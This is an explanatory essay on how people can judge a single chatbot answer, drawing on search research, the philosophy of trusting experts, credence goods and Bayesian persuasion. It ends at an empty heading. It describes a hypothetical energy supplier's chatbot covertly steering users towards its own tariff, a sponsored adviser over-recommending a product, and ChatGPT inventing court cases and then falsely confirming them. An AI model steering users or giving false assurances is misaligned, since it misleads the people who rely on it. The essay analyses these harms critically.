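# Judging a single chatbot answer: persuasion, dependence and the evidence on trust

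## From a list of sources to one answer

A chatbot is a program that replies to questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Many people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine, such as what a symptom might mean, how a tax rule works or which of two products to buy. A search engine would have returned a ranked list of web pages by different authors, but a chatbot returns a single answer, meaning one composed reply shown without rival replies or a list of competing sources.

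Search engines have moved in the same direction. For many queries, Google now shows an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its list of links. Google says these summaries reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Because the links are still there, an Overview is a single answer only for readers who stop at the summary.

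Researchers want to know whether people can tell when a chatbot's single answer is wrong, one-sided or written in someone else's interest. They also want to know how much people miss these problems because they have nothing to compare the answer with. Studying this requires some knowledge of how chatbots produce their answers.

### One question, followed twice

A homeowner with a failing gas boiler might search the web for help choosing between a new boiler and a heat pump, an electric device that draws warmth from the outside air. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) divides such a search into four steps: wording the query, selecting sources, working through them, and putting together a conclusion. The search engine does part of the selecting by ranking the ten or so links on the first results page, using rules that its owner does not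 publish in full. The homeowner does nearly everything else. The links might lead to a government advice page, a boiler manufacturer, a newspaper, a heat-pump installer and a forum where owners complain. The homeowner can see who published each one, opens two or three, and decides whom to believe.

Gienapp and colleagues point out that a chatbot handles every step after the wording of the query. The homeowner only writes the question and reads the reply.

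According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the software typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries before sending them to outside search companies. It may draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories of earlier chats, and it may send narrower queries after the first results come back. A homeowner's question about replacing a boiler could become "heat pump running costs old house" or "heat pump problems cold weather", which would bring back rather different pages.

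In the next step, retrieval, a chatbot searches for documents and uses them to write its answer. Several parties influence which documents it uses, mostly out of the user's sight. The search company supplies candidates; OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as one such company for business and education accounts. OpenAI then ranks the results by what its help page calls "multiple factors", without listing them. Commercial agreements also affect what is available. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI prepared for the launch of ChatGPT search by signing deals to include content from media companies, including The Atlantic and Vox. Publishers also have some influence. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, although Google could still read those sites.

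The sources this process produces differ a good deal from those on a results page. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and measured overlap as the number of sources two lists share, divided by the number of distinct sources in both lists together, so identical lists score 1. For queries comparing two products, which are close to the homeowner's case, AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results scored 0.11. With about nine sources on each side, that is roughly two in common. The AI systems also retrieved more content that Google owns, and less from government and educational sites. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found similarly low overlap with Google across four AI systems, using 1,000 questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The homeowner therefore cannot treat the chatbot's reply as a summary of what a Google search would have shown, although low overlap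 does not make the chatbot's sources worse.

Chatbots sometimes answer without retrieving any sources. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could answer each query with or without searching the web. On average, the model consulted less than one web page per question and drew the rest of its answer from its training.

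The model then writes the answer. Gienapp and colleagues describe systems that retrieve documents and write from them, and systems that write first and look for supporting documents afterwards. The finished replies look much the same, but in the second design the system finds the cited source after writing the claim, which may have come from somewhere else. The model also arranges and phrases the material. A reply that opens with the purchase price of a heat pump reads differently from one that opens with thirty years of fuel bills, even if both contain the same figures.

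Two further influences, training and the system prompt, were in place before the homeowner typed anything. In training, the developer chooses the text a model learns from and the kinds of reply it rewards. MarTech's *ChatGPT search officially launches* quotes OpenAI's description of its 2024 search model as a version of GPT-4o with extra training on artificial data, some of it derived from the outputs of another OpenAI model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, which the user normally does not see. An energy supplier could instruct its website chatbot to bring up the supplier's own heat-pump tariff whenever a user mentions heating, and the reply need not reveal that instruction.

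### What the list showed, and what citations put back

A results page displays several things that a single answer removes:

- rival sources, so that the homeowner knows other accounts exist;
- their names, which let a reader discount a boiler manufacturer's page on heat pumps before opening it;
- their order, a crude signal of standing that a reader can override by scrolling down;
- their disagreement.

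Kirsten and colleagues measured the disagreement among search results by taking questions that allow only a "yes", "no" or mixed verdict and labelling each of Google's top ten results separately. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the queries. Some of that variety may come from short snippets that give no clear verdict, but a reader of the list would at least see that the matter was not simple. The AI systems gave one verdict each time, which was yes in 55% of cases, no in 19% and mixed in 26%. So a single answer can report a dispute, but whether the reader learns of it depends on the system.

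The team also repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness turned down as far as each system allowed, and between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system. Google's AI Overview first said, correctly, that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does. These tests date from September 2025 and newer models may be more consistent, but a person who asks only once cannot see the variation.

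Citations restore part of what the list showed, because they name sources and let a reader open a page to check a claim. The 7,583 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 had a median of eight references. Nearly 30% of the cited web domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so citations can also lead readers to sources they would not have found there.

The citations are a weaker aid than they appear, though. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each with the pages cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the point, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for the rest the cited pages conflicted with one another. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the team could not read cited videos and social media posts. If those sources supported every claim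 counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%. But a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice when a source contradicts it. OpenAI's help page therefore advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

Multiple citations also don't guarantee a range of views. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Chinese-language summaries from the two companies and found that Baidu's references were much more concentrated on a few websites. An answer's eight links could all lead to heat-pump installers. Citations cover only the pages a system used, so readers can't see which ones it passed over.

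### The dilemma of the direct answer

Search engines began giving answers well before chatbots arrived. By 2011, the first result for "weather" on the major engines was the forecast itself instead of a link to a weather site. *Addressing People's Information Needs*, an analysis of search records, found that such answers can reduce people's engagement with the rest of the page. Search engines later added boxes with definitions, facts and highlighted extracts. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa then removed the page altogether. In a talk printed in *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020), the report of a 2019 research seminar, Martin Potthast observed that voice-only systems usually give no hint that there are answers beyond the first.

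Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) named the resulting trade-off in *The dilemma of the direct answer*. They describe search technology moving from compiling sources towards "oracle machinery" that recommends one source or extracts an answer from it. Users appear to like this. In exchange for speed and convenience, they accept a risk of error and what Potthast's talk calls a "reduced hypothesis space", meaning they consider a narrower range of possibilities before deciding. The homeowner who browses a list may find a third option, such as a hybrid system that pairs a small heat pump with a boiler, or advice to insulate the loft first. A direct answer to "boiler or heat pump?" can be correct and still leave out both.

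There is good evidence that direct answers are convenient. In an eye-tracking study, *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) found that they reduced searchers' effort and raised their satisfaction. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports a randomised experiment in which people chose between two vehicles. The researchers likewise expected language models to make search more efficient and more satisfying. They found that ordinary search also had a strength. Because so many web pages already compare cars, people using a search engine needed fewer than four queries on average to find correct answers.

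It is less clear what people lose when they get one answer instead of a list. Kirsten and colleagues counted the topics that each kind of output covered, and the AI systems averaged between 71% and 78% of them, against 78% for Google's top ten results. The list did better on ambiguous questions. For most questions, then, a composed answer does not leave out whole topics more often than a list does. People also rarely look beyond the first ten results, and often not beyond the third, so the fair comparison is between one composed answer and the two or three links that a hurried person would have opened.

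Older answer boxes quoted one identifiable page. From about 2023, systems from You.com, Microsoft, Google, Perplexity and Baidu wrote new text from many pages, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in 2024. Gienapp and colleagues call this a fourth generation of web search and argue that it suits questions like "Should I get life insurance?", which no single document settles. Readers gain most from having someone else do the synthesis on such questions, but they are also least able to check it. Composed answers also tend to appear for these questions. Xu and colleagues found that Google produced an Overview for 65% of searches phrased as questions and for under 10% of the rest.

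### Four faults an answer can have

Detection means a user noticing that an answer is false, slanted or steered. People notice these faults at different rates, so if a study finds a high detection rate for one fault, that is weak evidence about the others.

An error is a false statement, for example that heat pumps stop working below freezing. A statement that agrees with a source can still be an error, because the source may be wrong.

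An omission leaves out something that would have mattered to the user. The reply might compare prices accurately but fail to mention a government grant that pays for part of a heat pump.

Slant is a one-sided selection or framing of material, and it can occur even when every statement is true. An answer with three paragraphs on the disruption of installing a heat pump and half a sentence on lower running costs would be slanted, whether or not anyone intended it.

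Steering means wording or ordering an answer to move the user towards a choice someone else wants. The energy supplier's instruction to promote its own tariff is an example. Steering often works through slant or omission. The same paragraph could be accidental slant from one chatbot and deliberate steering from another, and the reader can't tell which from the paragraph alone.

A single outside fact can expose an error, but to notice an omission or a slant, a reader needs some idea of what else the answer could have contained. Readers can get that idea from a list of rival sources but not from a single reply. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) warns that these flaws may not be evident to users, particularly those who are new to the topic. Such users are epistemically dependent, meaning that they believe something because a source says so and cannot check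 the reasons themselves.

### Reliance, trust and persuasion

Reliance is accepting an answer or acting on it, and overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong. For example, in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions with the help of ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. They gave fewer correct answers when the Overview they saw was wrong. Reliance is not a fault in itself, because people who reject a correct answer miss out on its benefit.

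Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the source is right. It is hard to acquire without feedback from outside the conversation that later shows whether the answer was correct. The homeowner will get a heating bill next winter for the system they bought, but can't compare it with what the other system would have cost to run.

Persuasion is a change that a message causes in what a person believes or chooses, whether or not anyone intended it. Grossman and colleagues found that on sensitive questions a third of Google's AI Overviews took a stance, compared with about 6% of the replies from Gemini, Google's chatbot. A summary that takes a side can persuade readers even if no one at the company cares which side it is. Persuasion can also lead people to the truth. A homeowner who believes that heat pumps are useless in cold countries, and drops that belief after reading an accurate answer,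 has been persuaded and is better informed.

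## What a person needs in order to judge an expert

Most of what anyone believes comes from other people. The homeowner with the failing boiler may believe that burning gas releases carbon dioxide and that a heat pump works on the same principle as a refrigerator, but has probably tested neither. Philosophers have long asked when it is reasonable to trust what other people say. They mostly had human experts in mind, but their answers also show what a person could use to judge a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject.

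### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that this did not make it irrational to hold them.

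Hardwig considers a person, A, who has carried out an inquiry and has good reasons to believe something. A second person, B, has not done the inquiry but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally share A's belief, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, assess the evidence or perhaps even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

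B's reasons concern A rather than the subject. If the homeowner learns that an engineer has studied heat pumps for twenty years, the evidence about heat pumps is no stronger than before. Hardwig concludes that B has no evidence for the belief itself, and that a chain of trust must end with someone who has such evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the first conclusion and argues that we can accept our dependence on experts without it. On either view, B needs some reason to think that A knows.

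Hardwig also argues that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists have to rely on others too. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

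This kind of trust has two limits that matter for chatbots. First, Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, because a layperson can often find out who has done the work without being able to tell who is right. A layperson may not know whether a chatbot's answer involved any inquiry, because some answers come from training alone. Second, a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. Signs of bias matter more to a layperson than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

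### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as "blind". Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic, because people can learn a lot about a speaker without learning the speaker's subject. For example, if you were resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the passing traffic, you would probably believe them. You would stop believing them if you opened your eyes and saw that they were wearing a blindfold.

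Goldman took up a narrower problem than Hardwig's. A novice hears two supposed experts disagree and must decide which of them deserves more trust. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other's;
- agreement from additional experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
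- the experts' track records.

Someone reading a single answer has only one candidate expert and doesn't know whether another would disagree. Some of the evidence on the list is therefore unavailable, and the rest becomes more or less useful.

An argument can help a novice directly or indirectly. It helps directly if the novice can check its premises and see that the conclusion follows. This is often impossible, because experts rely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. Most homeowners can't judge a claim about a heat pump's efficiency in January, but they can check one about the size of last year's gas bill. A chatbot's answer can still help in this direct way. The homeowner can even ask for a cost calculation and redo it with their own bills.

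The indirect route requires two speakers. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, a novice who can't follow the details still has some reason to think the first knows more. A reader with a single answer doesn't have this evidence, because there is no second speaker to compare. A chatbot can write out the case for each side, but the same system then supplies both speakers, so a better performance by one isn't evidence that it knows more.

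In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) of Google warn that the reasoning a model displays may be a plausible explanation for an output that was fixed in advance. Citations can mislead too. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) describes a finding that citations raised users' trust even when they were randomly generated. Readers who don't open the links may trust an answer simply because it has citations.

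**Agreement.** A single answer doesn't show whether anyone else agrees with it. It may include the claim that most engineers recommend a heat pump, but that claim comes from the same source. The homeowner can look for other opinions, but Goldman argues that a second opinion adds weight only if its holder would have been less likely to agree had the first opinion been false. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's word.

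Two chatbots could fail this test if they learned the same mistake from the same web pages. An ordinary search may do better, but several of the websites it finds may have copied one original. Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources used for AI answers and those in Google's results.

**Third parties.** Goldman treats degrees, licences and work experience as records of what other experts thought of a person. Chatbots have some equivalents. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues apply his list to chatbots and note that ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams. But they cite critics who argue that a model is likely to be reliable only on subjects well covered in its training text, and users can't inspect that text. The homeowner may therefore learn little from a good exam result about whether an answer on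 heat pumps in old stone houses is reliable.

Heersmink and colleagues add that with most instruments, some expert understands the device well enough to vouch for it. Nobody can currently do this for everything a language model produces, and they call this an "epistemic responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Grindrod. Specialists can still check a particular answer, and people who study the models can advise on when errors are likely. Human experts also work within institutions that support their credibility. Marchal and colleagues mention peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. Third parties do appraise chatbots, but less thoroughly than they appraise a doctor or a certified heating engineer.

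Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can take this into account, but a chatbot may combine both kinds of study in one answer without mentioning who funded them.

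The homeowner usually can't see a chatbot's system prompt or the commercial agreements behind its answers, so they have less evidence of bias. But they can still see which company runs it, and have good reason to be wary when an energy supplier's chatbot recommends a tariff. Knowing the company helps least when a bias can't easily be traced to a particular party. Goldman notes that outsiders struggle to spot a bias that a whole field shares, and Heersmink and colleagues raise a similar worry about biases that models absorb from their training text.

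An expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, according to Goldman. Many claims become easy to check later, so novices can often judge past answers even in a subject where they can't judge current ones. In 2000, only a specialist could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. Similarly, people who could never repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works again. If someone repeatedly picks the right repair from a long list of possibilities, luck is an unlikely explanation.

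Track record is the most usable of the five for judging a chatbot, provided the user gets feedback. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap soon finds out whether the advice was any good, and experimenters have tested how well people learn from such repeated feedback. The homeowner, who buys a heating system perhaps once in fifteen years, can learn much less this way. A chatbot's record on taps also may not carry over to its advice on heating, or to next month's version of the same chatbot.

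### Why familiar strategies may fail

In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus (2025) asks how an ordinary reader decides whether to believe a claim on a screen, whereas Goldman asks how to choose between experts. Magnus discusses five strategies people already use online: relying on a source's authority, judging whether the style sounds expert, judging whether the content is plausible, testing the source on known facts, and comparing several sources. Some of these overlap with Goldman's list. Magnus adds an explanation of why the strategies work with human writers and why chatbots disrupt them.

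Style is the clearest example of a sign of expertise that stops being useful with language models. A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because it is hard to pick up the language without some of the content. A language model learns to reproduce the style of experts whether or not the content is right. Style could already mislead people about human experts. Goldman warned that well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

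Testing a source on facts you already know, which Magnus calls calibration, relies on another regularity. If a person answers correctly up to the edge of your knowledge, it would be a strange coincidence for theirs to run out at the same point. A chatbot's knowledge can be patchier. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and got fairly good answers. He then asked about the related "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of papers, and the answers were often terrible. When he asked about the thesis without the earlier questions, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. Those questions had apparently led it to produce an answer, so a user who had tested it first would have been worse off.

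One of those answers credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the thesis's name shows that two of the three are wrong. Magnus accepts that judging whether content is plausible helps people reject absurd replies like this one. It gives them less reason to accept a plausible reply, because a chatbot's wording does not reliably show whether a statement is a guess or a report. This test would lead the homeowner to reject a claim that heat pumps run on petrol, but probably not an efficiency figure that was wrong by a third.

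Magnus's argument about authority is less persuasive. He claims that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only language, not the world that language describes. He considers the objection that researchers found an internal representation of the board in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. He replies that a chatbot's training text covers everything from game records to Shakespeare's *Othello*, so any such representation competes with many other influences. His reply shows that errors are possible, but not how common they are. His main example comes from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and today's chatbots can search the web. The point about style is more persuasive. If a chatbot writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, greater accuracy makes its errors rarer but no easier to spot.

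Readers once had similar doubts about Wikipedia, whose articles have many, often unknown, authors. Magnus thinks people partly just got over them, but he also credits policies that made it harder to insert false information. He is unsure what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. He does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, and he allows that other strategies, or combinations of these, might work. He advises trusting a chatbot only for a reason one could explain clearly.

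### The case for trusting a reliable source

A user might say they trust a chatbot because it is usually right. People often trust other sources for the same reason. They believe a thermometer without knowing how it works, and look up dates in an encyclopedia without checking the references. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock.

This defence rests on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman set out a version of it in 1979. Marchal and colleagues draw on it to argue that an AI system's outputs can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand anything or intend to inform anyone. The homeowner who gets a correct answer from a reliable chatbot could then know that answer without checking it. In *Believing on Trust*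 (2014), Kappel likewise argues that the kind of trust Hardwig described can provide justification and knowledge.

Hardwig's own argument also supports the defence. He points out that a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake will still do better than one who relies on their own opinion. It seems quite possible that a chatbot's answers about heating are right more often than the conclusions the homeowner would reach after an evening of searching. If so, insisting on independent judgment would leave the homeowner with more false beliefs. It would also be odd to insist on it only for chatbots, since few people verify what they learn from doctors or newspapers.

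Philosophers disagree about what status an AI system gains by being reliable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that predictive accuracy does not make a system an expert. Majszak and Sartori, responding to a similar objection from the philosopher Boisseau, argue that a system can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that the categories of instrument and expert may overlap. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts part of this defence, arguing that language models can reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but that users who settle for correct results may stop trying to understand them.

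The defence explains well how people can learn from chatbots, but not how they could tell when a chatbot is wrong. It is reasonable to generally trust a source that is right 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't help people identify the 5% of answers that are wrong. A thermometer measures only temperature, and its owner can check it against a second thermometer, whereas a chatbot answers almost any question and its accuracy can vary with the subject and the wording.

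A source that is reliable in this sense can also be slanted. Even if every belief the homeowner took from a slanted answer were true, the lopsided picture could still lead them to a poor decision.

### Whether follow-up questions count as new evidence

Users can also question a chatbot, unlike a thermometer or an encyclopedia. Heersmink and colleagues note that users can challenge incorrect premises and that the chatbot may admit an error when pressed. The homeowner might ask "Are you sure?" and take a confident yes as further support. Goldman's test for second opinions can be applied to this second answer, although he devised it for groups of people.

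The test uses Bayes's rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In an invented example, the homeowner starts out 50% confident that a claim is true. The chatbot makes claims of this kind 90% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. Its answer is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the homeowner's confidence should rise to 75%.

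The homeowner then asks whether the chatbot is sure, and it confirms the claim. How much this adds depends on how the chatbot treats its own mistakes:

| How often the second reply confirms the first | Confidence after a confirmation |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time, whether the first was right or wrong | 75% |
| 95% when the first was right, 60% when it was wrong | 83% |
| As often as an independent source of equal quality would | 90% |

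The confirmation in the first row is no evidence for the claim. Goldman calls a source like this a "non-discriminating reflector", because its agreement doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The same reasoning applies to retractions. A retraction is a useful warning if the chatbot withdraws its mistakes more often than its correct claims, but it is no evidence of a mistake if the chatbot gives way to anyone who objects.

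A 2023 court case comes close to the first row. The court fined two lawyers after they submitted judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Magnus, one of the lawyers had tried to confirm with ChatGPT that the opinions were genuine, and it answered that a second check had turned them up in legal databases. It had no access to those databases, so it would presumably have given much the same assurance about real cases. A chatbot that can search could now look the cases up, and its reply would be better evidence if it did.

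Everything earlier in a conversation influences a model's next reply, including its own first answer. Starting a new conversation removes that influence. Some verdicts changed when Kirsten and colleagues repeated their questions, so asking again can show that an answer is unstable. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it is correct, because the same training and sources can produce the same mistake twice. Marchal and colleagues report that models generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback, but the study they cite dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

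Hardwig saw a related problem with human experts. A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good, so the expert ends up judging them. He thought a layperson who asked the right questions could expose only the more obvious frauds.

Some follow-up questions work better than this. According to Goldman, a second opinion counts for more when the person holding it reached it by a separate route or examined the first opinion critically before agreeing. The homeowner could ask the chatbot to find the government's own figures and then open the page, which is new evidence that the chatbot only helped to locate. They could also ask what other options exist. The reply might mention loft insulation or a hybrid system that the first answer left out, and the homeowner doesn't need to have heard of either to ask. Follow-up questions are therefore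 more useful for filling in omissions than for confirming claims.

Follow-up questions offer the least protection against steering. If an energy supplier has instructed its chatbot to promote the supplier's own tariff, that instruction still applies when a homeowner asks whether a competitor is cheaper. A rival source would not be under the same instruction, and researchers have used formal models of advisers to study how much such a rival would reveal.

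## What a single adviser can hide and a rival can reveal

Economists studied people's dependence on self-interested experts decades before chatbots existed. Their usual examples were mechanics, doctors and salespeople, who know more than their customers and earn more from some recommendations than from others.

### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

When a mechanic replaces a car's brake shoes and the brakes then work well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old shoes were worn, because new ones work just as well if the old ones didn't need replacing. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives this example and that of a surgeon who removes a healthy appendix. Bad outcomes can be equally hard to interpret. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may later start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

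Services like these are credence goods. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending an earlier classification. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrate that classification in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with clothes, which buyers can judge by inspection before they pay, and wine, which they can judge by drinking. Buyers of a credence good may never learn what they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the worry therefore continues after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

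Users can judge some chatbot advice, such as how to fix a dripping tap, by trying it. Advice on whether to replace a boiler is closer to a credence good, which is hard to judge even afterwards, because a warm house and a satisfied user are weak evidence that the advice was right.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, describes three ways for a seller of credence goods to cheat. Undertreatment leaves the problem unsolved, overtreatment solves it with a more expensive treatment than necessary, and overcharging bills for a more expensive treatment than the buyer received. Erlei also sets out what standard theory predicts in a simple market where buyers are equally likely to have a big or a small problem and gain 10 if an expert solves it. The cheap treatment solves only the small problem. If nothing restrains them, experts always supply the cheap treatment and bill for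 the expensive one, while competition pushes the price down to 3. Buyers expect this but still use the experts. Half of them gain 7 and the other half lose 3 because their problem goes unsolved, for an average gain of 2, which is more than the 1.6 they would get by staying away. In Erlei's experiments, people tended to do better than this prediction, partly because human experts were more honest than the theory assumes.

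Two rules can limit the cheating. Liability obliges the expert to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability lets buyers see which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging. Neither rule prevents overtreatment. If a homeowner buys a new heating system when the old boiler needed only a new valve, the heating works and the invoice is accurate, so the seller has satisfied both rules.

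Another safeguard, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss in a review of this research, is to separate diagnosis from treatment. A chatbot can provide that separation if its developer earns nothing from heating sales and so, unlike an installer, has no stake in whether the homeowner repairs or replaces the system. A chatbot that belongs to an energy supplier or has a sponsor combines the two roles again.

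### Qualities that show only in comparison

Buyers can also misjudge something even with all the facts about it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more.

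The side-by-side preference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The preference among students who saw only one dictionary was much less certain (p = .1), but the reversal between the two ways of judging was clear (t = 4.56, p < .001).

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but they all knew that a torn cover was a defect. Students who saw a second dictionary could compare the number of entries.

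A hiring study described in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) produced a stronger reversal. Students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. Students who saw both offered the more experienced programmer $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one offered $26,800 for the experienced programmer and $32,700 for the one with better grades.

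Someone reading a single chatbot answer is like the student who saw only one dictionary. Without another answer to compare, it is easier to judge whether the prose is clear and the tone confident than whether the answer is complete. A reader who finds five considerations in an answer about heat pumps can't tell whether that is most of them or a small part. This is a prediction for experiments to test, because Hsee's results concern products and job candidates rather than answers.

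Knowing the normal range for a feature can help people judge an option even without a rival to compare it with. In a study reported by Hsee and colleagues, 202 students priced two CD players, one holding 5 discs with 0.003% sound distortion and the other holding 20 with 0.01%. Students who saw both put a higher price on the player with cleaner sound ($228 against $204), but those who saw only one priced the larger-capacity player higher ($256 against $212). The researchers then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Among these students, even those who saw only one player priced the one with cleaner sound higher ($222 against $177). A chatbot could likewise give the normal range for heat-pump efficiency next to the figure for one model, which would help as long as the range was accurate.

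Comparison can also mislead by making trivial differences look important. The CD-player study doesn't show that anyone could hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01%, and a buyer takes home only one machine. A homeowner with two brochures might pay extra for a heat pump that is one decibel quieter and never notice the benefit. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging, alone or side by side, is reliable. Whoever draws up a comparison chooses what goes into it, so a chatbot's table is still one source's selection.

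### Misleading people who reason correctly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that people can end up with the wrong choice even when they know what an adviser wants and allow for it. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor never lies to the judge, but decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, then reports the results in full.

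The same numbers apply to a chatbot with a sponsor. Suppose a sponsored product suits 30 of every 100 users, and each user will buy it only if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. The chatbot can tell which users the product suits and earns a commission on every sale. Without advice nobody buys, because the chance that it suits them is only 30%. An honest chatbot would recommend the product to the 30 people it suits and make 30 sales.

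The adviser earns more by recommending the product to the 30 users it suits and to 30 of the other 70. A user who receives a recommendation can work out that the product suits half of the 60 people who received one. The chance that it suits them is therefore exactly 50%, so they buy. Sales double to 60, and half the buyers get a product that doesn't suit them, even though every user knew the adviser's policy and applied Bayes's rule correctly.

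This works partly because the adviser is honest with the remaining 40 users. They get no recommendation and can be certain that the product is wrong for them, so a recommendation still carries some information. One more unsuitable recommendation would lower the chance that a recommended product is right for the user to 30 in 61, or about 49%, and nobody would buy. In general, the largest share of users the adviser can sell to is the starting chance divided by the chance that buyers demand, which here is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If buyers demanded 75%, it could sell to only 40%, and a quarter of those buyers would have the wrong product.

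The outcome is much worse if users assume that the adviser is honest. It can then recommend the product to everyone, and everyone buys.

| Out of 100 users | Buyers | Buyers it doesn't suit | Users who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Honest adviser | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Sponsored adviser, users know its policy | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Sponsored adviser, users assume it is honest | 100 | 70 | 30 |

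Users who know the policy make only as many correct decisions as they would with no adviser, so the adviser gets all the benefit of its knowledge. Users who trust the adviser blindly do far worse than they would without it.

Complete distrust also does harm. If users can't see the policy and suspect that the adviser recommends the product to everyone, they will ignore the recommendation and nobody will buy, including the 30 people who would have benefited. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when people reason correctly, an adviser who can commit to a visible policy does at least as well as with any other form of communication. In this example, the adviser can therefore sell to at most 60% of such people, and only mistaken trust lets it sell to more.

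### What a rival can expose

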